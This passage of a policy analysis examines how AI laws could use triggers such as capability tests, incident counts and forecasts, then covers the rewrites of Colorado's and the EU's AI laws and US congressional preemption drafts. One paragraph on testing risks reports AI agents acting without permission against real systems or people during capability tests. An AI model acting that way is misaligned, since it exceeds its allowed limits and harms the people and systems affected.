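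Chance alone can make a test unreliable when a model's true success rate is close to the threshold. Suppose a trigger fires when a model completes at least 50 of 100 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would trigger it 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 55 per cent would fail to trigger it 13 per cent of the time. If the second model's developer ran five equivalent tests and reported only the lowest score, the model would avoid the trigger about half the time. With 1,000 tasks, both models would almost always be classified correctly on a single test. But hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write, and adding more does not help if they all test the wrong thing.

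A developer can also get a low score without cheating, by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Scores depend on the tools a model has, how long it may work, how well the testers prompt it and which version they test. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which companies use internally and which comply with any request. A public version may refuse every hacking task in a test that the internal version passes. If the law is concerned with theft of the model or misuse by employees, the internal version's score matters more, so the law should specify the version and require a serious attempt to bring out the ability.

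Tests also become outdated as models improve. METR's measurements of task length became unreliable above 16 hours, so they could not have shown whether a model had reached a trigger set at 40 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but a statute that names a particular test may not allow a replacement. A better statute would name the ability, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help, and let a technical body choose the tests. It would still need a default rule for the months when no adequate test exists.

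A compute threshold gives warning before training, but a capability test can't be run until a model exists. Even a test before public release may come late, because the company may already be using the model to write its software or run its research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address internal use through quarterly summaries, but Kwon and Casper note that neither defines "extensively", a word on which the duty depends. A legislature could instead require tests at set points during training, though this would cause some delay.

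Testing also carries some risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two developers each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems or people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events across ten test runs. These events are also evidence, but a score on a set of tasks would not include them.

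### Incident reports

Incidents are evidence of harm, or something close to it, and using them as a trigger doesn't require anyone to predict which ability will cause that harm. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. These deadlines help a regulator respond to a single event, but a legislature would also need a count that is comparable from year to year to use incidents as a trigger for changing the law.

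Public incident counts don't adjust for how much people use AI. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55 per cent. But people also used AI more, and journalists paid it more attention. If use doubled and reporting habits stayed the same, incidents per use fell by more than a fifth. A trigger based on the raw count would fire as AI became more popular, even if it was getting safer.

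Companies can keep an official count down by not reporting incidents. If ten serious incidents in a year would trigger stricter rules, the developer that has the tenth has a strong reason to decide that it was not serious. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in either state law. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even with mandatory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. They suggest starting with a narrow definition of what companies must report, adding voluntary reports from users, and protecting people who come forward. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. A law that uses incident counts as a trigger could also punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

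In November 2026 the European Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents there had been. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the number, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An open letter to EU leaders, which the newsletter also describes, complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked for the capacity to check them.

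Even if reporting is honest, a count of rare catastrophes gives no early warning. If the chance of one is 2 per cent a year, there is a 94 per cent chance that none will occur in three years. If the annual chance doubles to 4 per cent, the chance of none is still 88 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe therefore does little to show which of the two risks applies. A trigger based on the first catastrophe will not be met in most three-year terms, and in the rest it will be met only after the harm has occurred.

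Near misses can help because they are more common than catastrophes. If there are 500 near misses for every catastrophe, a 2 per cent annual risk of catastrophe means about ten near misses a year and a 4 per cent risk means about 20. A regulator could notice that difference within a year or two. With only 50 near misses per catastrophe, the figures would be about one and two a year, and chance would hide the difference for much longer. The method assumes that the ratio stays the same. If companies get better at preventing small failures but not large ones, near misses will fall while the risk of catastrophe remains.

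Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found three gaps in reporting: no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report, and no way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. If the worry is a rare disaster, these are the most important gaps to fill.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

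A forecast can also set off a trigger. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

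This is a company policy, not a law, but it shows that a trigger can take effect before there is proof. A threshold based only on observed evidence would not have been met while the company was preparing for what it expected to happen. When precautions take months to build, a warning that arrives at the same time as the danger leaves no time for them.

An expectation is hard to check. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided when it had met it and holds most of the evidence. METR's assessment that month gives the statement some outside support, but much of the evidence is secret. Another company with the same evidence could have reported that it expected nothing unusual, and might have preferred to if meeting the threshold had brought expensive duties.

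For a law, it would be safer to have an independent panel make the forecasts. Twice a year the panel could see the companies' confidential data and publish its estimate of the probability of a specified danger. A duty would begin once that estimate passed a set level, which could be well below certainty. In the earlier example of the $60 million obligation, acting at once was worthwhile above 29 per cent if early harm left lasting damage. A panel's estimate could fluctuate, as the AI Futures Project's did between August and November, so a duty that began after one estimate might look unnecessary by the next. That would be tolerable for a reporting duty, but much less so for an order to stop training a model.

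### How often the alarm is wrong

Even a good trigger is often wrong when it fires. Suppose each year has a 10 per cent chance of a change in AI that makes the current law unsuitable. A trigger detects 90 per cent of such changes, but it also fires in 10 per cent of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, the average results would be as follows.

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
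|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No change | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The trigger fires 180 times and is right in 90 of them, or half. False alarms are this common because there are nine quiet years for every year with a real change. Of the 820 years in which the trigger does not fire, only 10, about 1.2 per cent, contain a real change.

Whether a half-reliable alarm is good enough depends on the gains and losses from responding to it. Let B be the net gain from responding to a real change, C the loss from responding to a false one, and q the probability that an alarm is right. Responding is worthwhile if q × B > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently if q > C / (B + C).

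Suppose the alarm only reopens the rule, so that officials hold hearings and the legislature votes. If a false alarm costs $5 million in wasted time and a real one brings a net gain of $45 million because the law improves sooner, 10 per cent of alarms must be real to break even. At 50 per cent, each alarm is worth $20 million on average. Now suppose the alarm automatically bans a class of AI systems. If a false alarm costs $200 million in lost products and a real one brings a net gain of $100 million, 67 per cent must be real to break even. At 50 per cent, each alarm loses $50 million on average.

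An automatic ban can still make sense if the harm is large enough. If stopping a real danger brings a net gain of $1 billion, the alarm that triggers the ban needs to be right only 17 per cent of the time. Supporters of automatic bans usually have harms of that size in mind. But they also have to show that the ban would prevent the harm, and a ban in one country may not.

A second test can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, an alarm from both tests is right 90 per cent of the time. The ban in the $100 million case would then gain $70 million on average. But requiring both alarms catches only 81 per cent of real changes, and the second test takes time. A second benchmark adds much less if it shares a flaw with the first or relies on the same developer's figures, because their mistakes are then not independent. A compute threshold followed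 by a capability test is a better pair than two compute estimates.

False alarms become more common if any one of several triggers can reopen a law. With four independent indicators, each with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, at least one will fire in 34 per cent of quiet years. That may be acceptable for a short review of one definition, but after two unnecessary reopenings, legislators may not take a third seriously. Alarms are also less reliable when the change they are meant to detect is very rare. If the yearly chance of that change is 1 per cent instead of 10, only about 8 per cent of the original trigger's alarms are correct, which is slightly too low to justify even the $5 million review.

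A trigger that lifts a freeze on state laws is more like one that reopens a decision than one that imposes a ban. If such a trigger ended the 2026 draft's freeze early, some older state laws might revive, but otherwise each state would still have to decide whether to regulate AI development. The harm from a false alarm would be any conflicting rules that states adopted before Congress restored the freeze. Congress might fail to restore it, so supporters of the freeze have some reason to want a high threshold or a second test.

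A legislature could make a ban on developers temporary at first. The alarm would stop a release for 60 days, and the ban would then lapse unless an independent body had confirmed the danger. A false alarm would delay the release by 60 days rather than indefinitely, provided the independent body had enough staff to finish its work in time.

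## AI obligations changed before they applied: Colorado and the European Union

In 2024 Colorado and the European Union each passed a law on AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. Both rewrote their laws in 2026, before the main duties had begun. The European Commission had proposed starting the EU's duties once companies had the technical guidance they needed, but legislators chose fixed dates.

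| Date | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The governor signs SB 24-205, due to start in February 2026 | |
| August 2024 | | The AI Act enters into force, with high-risk duties due from August 2026 |
| August 2025 | Legislators move the start to 30 June 2026 | |
| November 2025 | | The Commission proposes a trigger with latest dates |
| March 2026 | | The Council and the Parliament opt for fixed dates |
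| April 2026 | A federal court blocks enforcement | |
| May 2026 | SB 26-189 replaces the 2024 law | Negotiators agree on fixed dates |
| July 2026 | | Regulation 2026/1744 makes the new dates law |
| January 2027 | SB 26-189 applies | |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | | High-risk duties apply |

### Colorado's two laws

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They had been working on a revision ever since, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Digital Policy Alert dates the first deliberation on the replacement, SB 26-189, to 1 May 2026. The legislature passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, 47 days before the old law was due to take effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out that the 2024 law will therefore never take effect.

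| Duty | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess a system's impact | Yes | No |
| Give the businesses that use a system documentation about it | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that AI is helping to decide about them | Yes | Yes |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
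| Let people correct their data and ask for human review | Yes | Yes, with review where "commercially reasonable" |

Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant whom its software ranked near the bottom. The 2024 law would have required the employer to assess the software for discrimination and take reasonable care to prevent it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead requires the employer to disclose that it uses such software, explain the software's role in the rejection, and let the applicant correct wrong data. Older state laws still prohibit discrimination. The new law divides fault between the software's developer and the employer, and cancels contract terms that would shift one side's liability for its own discrimination to the other. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the law also makes allowances for healthcare providers, insurers, lenders and schools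 that already follow other rules.

Colorado thus moved from preventing harm to helping people challenge it afterwards. This also changes what the state can learn, because an impact assessment can reveal that a system treats one group worse than another even if nobody complains. A rejected applicant who sees only one decision may have no reason to suspect a pattern.

### Why Colorado changed course

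Legislators had no evidence of how the 2024 duties worked, because no company had ever had to follow them, but they did face legal pressure. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred enforcement of the 2024 law while a lawsuit continued. The replacement came up for deliberation four days later. Legislators also faced federal pressure from an executive order of December 2025 that criticised Colorado's law.

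The timing suggests that the court order mattered, but the approaching start date could have caused the same rush. The replacement had broad support in both parties, and the three legislators who led the 2024 law, Robert Rodriguez, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, all put their names to it, so it was not simply a win for opponents of regulation. The three may have come to prefer the narrower law or feared ending up with nothing, and the vote is consistent with both explanations.

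A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the start of Colorado's new AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### The trigger the Commission proposed

The EU's AI Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. Stand-alone systems, used in areas such as employment, education and policing, were due to comply from 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, had until 2 August 2027. Companies were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, detailed technical specifications. A company that follows one can presume its product meets the corresponding legal requirement.

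By late 2025 the standards were not ready, and some member states had not appointed the authorities to supervise companies. On 19 November the European Commission proposed to start the duties only after it had formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. Stand-alone systems would have to comply six months after that decision, and built-in systems 12 months after it. Even without a decision, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for built-in systems.

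The proposal had most of the parts that a good trigger needs, including a default, but its indicator was weak. As the law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, standards alone would not have started the clock, because that required a decision by the Commission. "Adequate measures" could include standards, other technical specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The Commission would therefore have judged whether its own guidance was good enough, with no numerical test.

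The indicator also measured how ready the guidance was, not what AI systems could do or how much harm they caused. A sudden rise in harmful decisions by hiring software would therefore not have made the duties apply any sooner.

EU legislators rejected the trigger but adopted the proposal's latest start dates. This removed the chance of an earlier start without lengthening the maximum delay. For stand-alone systems, the trigger would have brought the duties forward only if the Commission had made its decision before 2 June 2027. If it had decided on 2 August 2026, the duties would have begun in February 2027, ten months before the date now in force.

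### Why legislators preferred dates

National governments came to oppose the trigger within three months. In February 2026 a compromise text removed it and kept the latest dates. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark agreed with "definitive deadlines", and Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. The European Parliament's committees took the same position on 18 March, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that the committees thought the trigger would create unacceptable uncertainty.

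For example, six months' notice is too short for a company that needs 12 months to redesign a product. It has to start work before the Commission decides, without knowing whether the standards are nearly finished, which is the problem the trigger was meant to solve. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) told clients to keep preparing, since nobody knew when the decision would come or whether the proposal would pass. With a fixed date of 2 December 2027, the same company knows it must start by December 2026 and can watch the draft standards until then.

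Longer notice would have helped, but the trigger would then have had little effect. With 12 months' notice for stand-alone systems and the same latest date, a decision after 2 December 2026 would not have changed when the obligations applied. A trigger of this kind needs a latest date well beyond the notice period, but the later that date is, the longer people may go without protection.

Fixed dates do nothing to get the standards finished. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027 that they faced in August 2026, unless legislators postpone the duties once more. The trigger had the same flaw, because its latest possible dates also applied whether or not the standards were ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) urges the Commission to have the supporting material in place "in due time", but only in its preamble, which does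 not create a binding duty.

Denmark had asked for guidance to be published at least six months before the duties began. The regulation sets some deadlines for guidance, but the one for advice on monitoring products after sale is 2 September 2027, only three months before stand-alone systems must comply.

Colorado's new law has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin. If the rules are not ready until that day, companies will have no time to adapt. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

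### A start date as a deadline

A start date, like a sunset, can force legislators to reconsider a law, but if they deadlock, the law's obligations take effect instead of expiring.

This gave the EU's legislators a strong reason to agree. Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that without an amendment by 2 August 2026, the original duties would have applied, probably before the standards existed. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Companies had known the likely new dates since the spring, but relying on them was risky until the final vote in late June.

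The deadline also affected what else legislators could put in the amendment. Spain wanted to add a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest, and Finland opposed adding bans that might push adoption closer to August. The regulation includes the ban, which starts on 2 December 2026 along with a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Spain's proposal became a binding rule in less than a year, while the high-risk duties will take effect 40 months after the Act entered into force.

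Legal duties can take effect later than legislators planned, so it matters when a sunset period starts. If the AI Act had carried a three-year sunset counted from August 2024, its high-risk duties would have expired four months before they began. Starting the period when the duties apply avoids this, but the legislature then waits longer for its first chance to let the law lapse.

### What the delay taught legislators

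The Commission's explanatory memorandum (2025) describes three consultations that drew 718 responses, a later call for evidence that drew 513, and a survey of small businesses that drew 106. The responses revealed missing standards, missing authorities and rising costs. They gave the Commission useful evidence about whether companies could comply, but little about whether the duties would protect anyone.

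The Commission prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no options worth comparing. But there was at least one alternative to compare, because four months later the Council and the Parliament had both chosen fixed dates instead.

Lobbying probably also contributed. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training certificates, reports that more than 40 European chief executives demanded a two-year pause and that the Commission refused in July 2025. That November, the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months. The missing standards gave the companies a good argument, so it is unclear from this sequence how much the lobbying achieved by itself.

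Two of the changes had reasons beyond preparation problems. The ban on sexual images addressed a harm that had become widespread since the Act passed. The other change relaxed a duty, which had applied since February 2025, for companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Businesses told the Commission that this duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators learned from a rule in operation in this case, but mainly about the burden on companies rather than whether better-trained staff made fewer mistakes.

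### The case that delay was prudent

The Commission, the Council and the Parliament all defend the delay as a way to make the duties workable. Without standards, a company might spend heavily on one reading of the law and then find that regulators prefer another. National authorities might also disagree, so a product could pass in one country and fail in another. In the formal models, such spending is a sunk cost, which favours waiting if useful information is about to arrive.

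Standards make compliance cheaper, but they do not show whether a system is harmful. Delaying the duties until standards are ready makes sense if the savings exceed the harm that the duties would have prevented in the meantime. The Commission forecast savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million from its whole package of amendments. The higher figure is slightly less than one euro for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. On that figure, the harm from the delay exceeded the savings if 16 months of high-risk duties would have prevented more than one euro of harm per resident.

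This test is crude because the forecast covers many changes besides the delay, may leave out the extra cost of complying without standards, and includes none of the benefits that a delayed product would have brought. A proper impact assessment could have made a better comparison.

In Colorado, supporters of the change can argue that a narrow law that survives is better than a broad one that a court has blocked. Disclosure duties are also easier to reverse than a duty to redesign products, and the models support starting with measures that are easier to reverse.

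### The case that it was lock-in

The civil liberties network European Digital Rights criticized the Commission's package as a rollback. One worry is that such delays become a habit and having no rule becomes the norm. The Commission's reason for the delay is that the standards are late, and it could give the same reason again in 2027.

Companies' incentives make this worry plausible. Suppose that preparing early for a new duty costs a company €10 million and preparing at the last minute costs €15 million. If the company thinks the duty will start on time with probability q, waiting costs it €15q million on average, which is cheaper than preparing early when q is below two-thirds. After one or two postponements, many companies may think q is below two-thirds and stop preparing. As the date approaches, they can truthfully tell legislators that the industry is not ready.

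The delay also has a permanent effect, because the EU regulation lets a company that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the start date keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but others have no such deadline. A hiring tool launched in October 2027 would have been covered under the original date and is now exempt. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but it gives a company some reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would make the product safer.

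The EU kept several of its original start dates. The first bans applied from February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025, and most transparency duties from August 2026. The duties it delayed were those that depended most on missing standards. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment left the Act's structure and risk-based approach in place.

The lock-in argument is stronger for Colorado than for the EU. The EU's high-risk duties will begin even if its legislators deadlock in 2027. Colorado would need a new law to restore its duty of care, impact assessments and risk programmes, so a deadlock there would leave them out of force.

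### Wasted preparation and missing data

Changing a law before it applies also wastes some of what companies have spent preparing for it. The Commission's forecast covers only future savings, and SB 26-189 does not require anyone to count past spending. A company that had prepared notices, documentation and a way for people to correct their data under Colorado's old law can probably adapt them to the new one. The state's AI law no longer requires impact assessments, though those already done may help the company defend against a discrimination claim or prepare for the EU's rules. Companies that ignored the old law lost nothing, and the loss falls mainly on those that prepared early and sell only in Colorado.

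Neither case can show whether the original duties would have worked. Colorado's never applied, and the EU's high-risk duties have not started, so there are no figures on harm under the rules to compare with earlier figures. This section includes both cases because legislators changed the duties before they applied, so the cases cannot show how often that happens.

The first regular evidence should come from Colorado. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office has brought and how often it gave companies a chance to correct a violation. These numbers will measure enforcement, not whether employers and lenders treat people more fairly. The reporting duty is in the same subsection as companies' right to 60 days to correct a violation, and that subsection expires on 1 January 2030. Companies will then lose that right unless legislators renew it.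 The legislature will have received two reports by then, and the law requires none on what happens afterwards.

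## Congress's attempts to freeze state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While Colorado was rewriting its AI law, politicians in Washington were trying to stop states from having such laws. The table compares their main proposals from May 2025 to June 2026, none of which Congress enacted.

| Proposal | Scope | Length | Trigger | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | State laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years | None | Congress | States may enforce again |
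| Senate compromise, mid-2025 | Similar, with more exceptions | Five years | None reported | Congress | States may enforce again |
| Executive order, December 2025 | State AI laws that the administration objects to | No end date | Not applicable | The president and the courts | The order continues |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | For Congress to set | For Congress to set | Congress | For Congress to set |
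| House draft, June 2026 | State laws specifically regulating AI model development | Three years | None | Congress | States may regulate again, and the main federal duties end |

The 2025 ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict AI but allowed laws that make AI easier to build or use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. It failed even after its term was cut from ten years to five. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated the shorter term with Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main backer in the Senate, but then withdrew her support, saying Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before blocking those of the states.

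In July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the majority, so the result does not mean that 99 senators oppose overriding state laws. Blackburn later drafted her own national framework, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. In 2025 she objected mainly that the states would lose their laws and get nothing in return, a problem that shortening the ban did not solve.

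Republican leaders next tried to put a ban into the annual defence bill, but gave up in December 2025. That month, President Trump signed an executive order. Because an executive order cannot cancel a state law, he used it to tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and to ask his advisers to propose legislation. The White House followed in March 2026 with a framework calling on Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. If Congress copied that phrase into a statute without defining it, courts would have to decide case by case which laws it covered.

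The June 2026 draft was the first of these proposals to offer substantial federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Bullock writes that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

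### What expires along with the ban

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) sets the same three-year limit on the ban on state laws, the duties to publish risk plans and report incidents, and the audits. The Commerce Department's power to write rules on risk plans and incident reports would expire at the same time, as would the section establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would run the system. The section-by-section summary from Trahan's office mentions an expiry date only for the ban, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the federal duties are permanent.

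The protection for whistleblowers has no end date, but it covers only people who report violations of federal AI law, and there will be much less of that law to violate once the other sections expire. The sponsors say that AI policy must be bipartisan to be "built to last", but the central parts of their draft would last three years.

The ban and the duties start at different times but end together. The earlier example of enactment on the last day of 2026 is no longer realistic, but it shows the order of events.

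| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The ban on state laws begins |
| 29 June 2027 | Deadline for the Center to open a channel for incident reports |
| 31 December 2027 | Deadline for the largest developers to publish risk plans and hire auditors |
| 1 January 2028 | First yearly reports on incidents and definitions |
| 1 January 2029 | Second yearly reports |
| 31 December 2029 | The ban and the main federal duties end |

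California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a risk plan. The draft would make that duty unenforceable immediately, but the federal one might not apply for up to a year. As a result, there might be no American law requiring these companies to have a plan for most of 2027. Most would probably keep the plans they have already published, but any company would be free to weaken its plan. Congress could close this gap by starting the ban on the day the federal duties begin.

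The schedule would also leave Congress with little evidence for deciding on renewal. The first yearly reports would be due the day after the deadline for hiring auditors, so they would probably contain no audit results. The second reports would cover about a year of audits. The third would be due on 1 January 2030, a day after the duty to write them expired.

The yearly advice on definitions covers "frontier developer", "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", which determine who owes the federal duties, but not "development", which determines what states may not regulate. The draft also does not require anyone to study how much the ban saved companies or which state laws it prevented. In 2029 Congress would know something about how the federal duties had worked, but might know very little about the ban's effects.

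Neither the 2025 House text nor the 2026 draft ties its ban to what AI can do. Some of the 2026 draft's audit rules do depend on events. For example, the Center can order an extra audit after a serious incident, and must revoke an auditor's licence if new technology has made the auditor's methods obsolete. An auditor who finds that a developer's violation poses an imminent catastrophic risk has seven days to refer the case to the attorney general.

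Congress could use that kind of finding as a trigger to end the ban early. A private auditor paid by the developer could then reopen lawmaking in fifty states, so Congress would probably want a public body to confirm the finding first.

### Which state laws the ban would block

The ban applies to laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent for interpreting it. He expects them to consider what a law does as well as how a state words it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for instance, California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let California do. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law might count as regulating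 development if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft bill says "AI model development". Few companies train leading models, while many build products on them. The draft explicitly lets states regulate products that contain a model once the developer has made that model available. The two readings would block very different sets of laws.

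| State law | Bullock | Out of Control |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Blocked | Blocked |
| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Almost certainly blocked | Arguably blocked in part |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Some almost certainly blocked | A few arguably blocked |
| Texas's TRAIGA, which forbids building AI for certain abusive purposes | Almost certainly blocked | Survives |
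| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Almost certainly blocked | Mostly survives |
| Idaho's law on chatbot safety | Uncertain | Survives |

The narrower reading is more convincing for Idaho and Colorado. A chatbot company can usually meet Idaho's requirements with filters, account settings and human review, and the law does not make model developers liable for other companies' violations. Many of the companies Colorado's law covers do not train their own models.

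But the draft also treats anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further for a particular purpose) as the developer of the new version. Many more companies fine-tune models than train leading ones from scratch. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the line to be hard to draw when a law requires a company to change how it trains, tests or designs a model before release.

Trahan's office reads the ban narrowly. Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call that the office lists two California laws, AB 2013 and part of SB 942, as preempted. It describes the three frontier laws as "federalized" because the draft replaces them with similar federal duties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also expects the frontier laws to be at risk and chatbot laws to survive. Bullock says that most AI safety advocates would drop their opposition if the sponsors amended the text to make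 the narrow reading explicit. Without an amendment, companies and states might spend much of the three years in court over what the ban covers.

Even on the narrow reading, the ban covers more models than the federal duties do. States could not regulate the development of any AI model, but the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. The duties to publish a plan and hire an auditor start at $500 million in revenue. Suppose a company trains a specialised biology model with 10^24 operations. Neither a state nor the Center, under the draft's new duties, could require the company to test the model for dangerous uses before release. The state could still regulate use of the model after release, but that would help little if the company had made it freely available to download.

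### The day the ban lapses

Preemption does not repeal a state law. In *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Supreme Court let Kansas enforce its existing ban on liquor sales against imported liquor, without passing the ban again, after Congress had removed the legal obstacle. On that precedent, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would probably become enforceable as soon as the federal ban ended, unless the states had repealed them.

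The draft's wording leaves some doubt about whether state laws would take effect again when the ban ends. It forbids states to "continue in effect" the laws it covers, as well as to enforce them, and it has no transition clause. The doubt is greater for a law passed during the ban, because the draft also forbids states to "establish" such laws. A cautious state would pass that law again in 2030. The 2025 ban forbade only enforcement, so after it ended a state might have sued companies for violating its law during those ten years, arguing that they still had to obey it.

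Most of the revived state duties would be familiar to large developers, because the federal duties closely follow them. In New York and Illinois, developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents instead of the federal 15 days, and they would have to file ownership information with both states. Illinois also requires an outside audit. The federal licensing system for auditors would have just ended, so Illinois would have to rely on its own, much vaguer standard of "demonstrated competence".

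Smaller companies might face a bigger change. AB 2013 requires developers to document their training data, and a company that kept no records during the ban might have to reconstruct them. Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to apply from 1 January 2027. If Bullock is right about Colorado, a ban that began the day before would keep the law from being enforced until the end of 2029. Companies there would then lose their right to 60 days to correct a violation one day after they first had to follow the law.

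All of this could happen without notice. Congress might renew the ban in the last week, or let it lapse and revive it retroactively, as it did with the ban on Internet access taxes. A careful company would have to prepare for both outcomes during 2029. A six-month grace period after expiry would give companies time to adjust, but it would also extend the ban by that long.

Congress could also renew the ban without the federal duties, because each section has its own expiry clause. Companies would prefer that outcome and could seek it in a must-pass budget bill. The sponsors' bargain was that states would give up some of their power in return for federal oversight. Under this outcome, companies would keep their protection from state laws after the oversight had ended. A sentence making the ban valid only while the federal duties remain in force would prevent this, unless Congress removed that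 sentence too.

### The case for a freeze

The best argument for a national rule is that companies develop a model once and offer it in every state. A developer could show different notices to users in Ohio and Texas, but it is unlikely to train a separate model for each. If California regulates training, it therefore affects the product Texans receive, although they have no vote in California. This is a good reason to separate development from use, as the draft does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the draft, concedes in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the division has "some intuitive appeal".

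Supporters also worry about conflicting rules. They argue that consistent national standards support innovation and reduce fragmentation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The policy analyst Dean Ball writes in the findings of his model statute that a growing patchwork of state rules on training and release is especially hard on start-ups and open-source developers.

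The existing frontier laws only weakly support this argument. They differ in details such as reporting deadlines and fines, but a company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. They apply only to developers of extremely large models, and their most demanding duties apply only to developers with high revenue, so few start-ups have to follow them. The argument is stronger for AB 2013 and for laws on automated decisions, which apply to smaller companies too. It may become stronger if many more states regulate model development and their rules start to conflict.

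The draft's findings include no estimate of what the patchwork costs, and the projection that Stout cites concerns privacy law. A useful estimate for AI would count only the extra cost of following several laws instead of one. Suppose three state laws would each cost a developer $2 million to follow separately, but three-quarters of the work is common to all three. Following all three would cost 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = $3 million, so replacing them with one similar federal law, at $2 million, would save $1 million. Adding the three separate costs would give a total of $6 million and put the saving at $4 million.

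The largest developers might not get even that saving, because the draft requires federally licensed audits and California's law does not. Bullock supports those parts of the draft because federal agencies can write detailed rules and supervise auditors far better than any state can. Overriding a few state laws may be justified if that is what it takes to build that capacity now. This is a better argument for the draft than the cost of the patchwork, but it does not apply to a freeze like the one proposed in 2025, which included no federal duties.

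### The case for leaving states free

Congress has already learned from state AI laws. Bullock notes that the draft copies parts of its transparency section almost word for word from California's SB 53. That law had been in force for a little over five months when he wrote, and he could already point to a weakness. The AI company xAI complies by publishing a brief, general document with little detail on how it manages risk, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for these documents. If Congress had blocked SB 53 in 2025, this weakness might have first appeared in a federal law.

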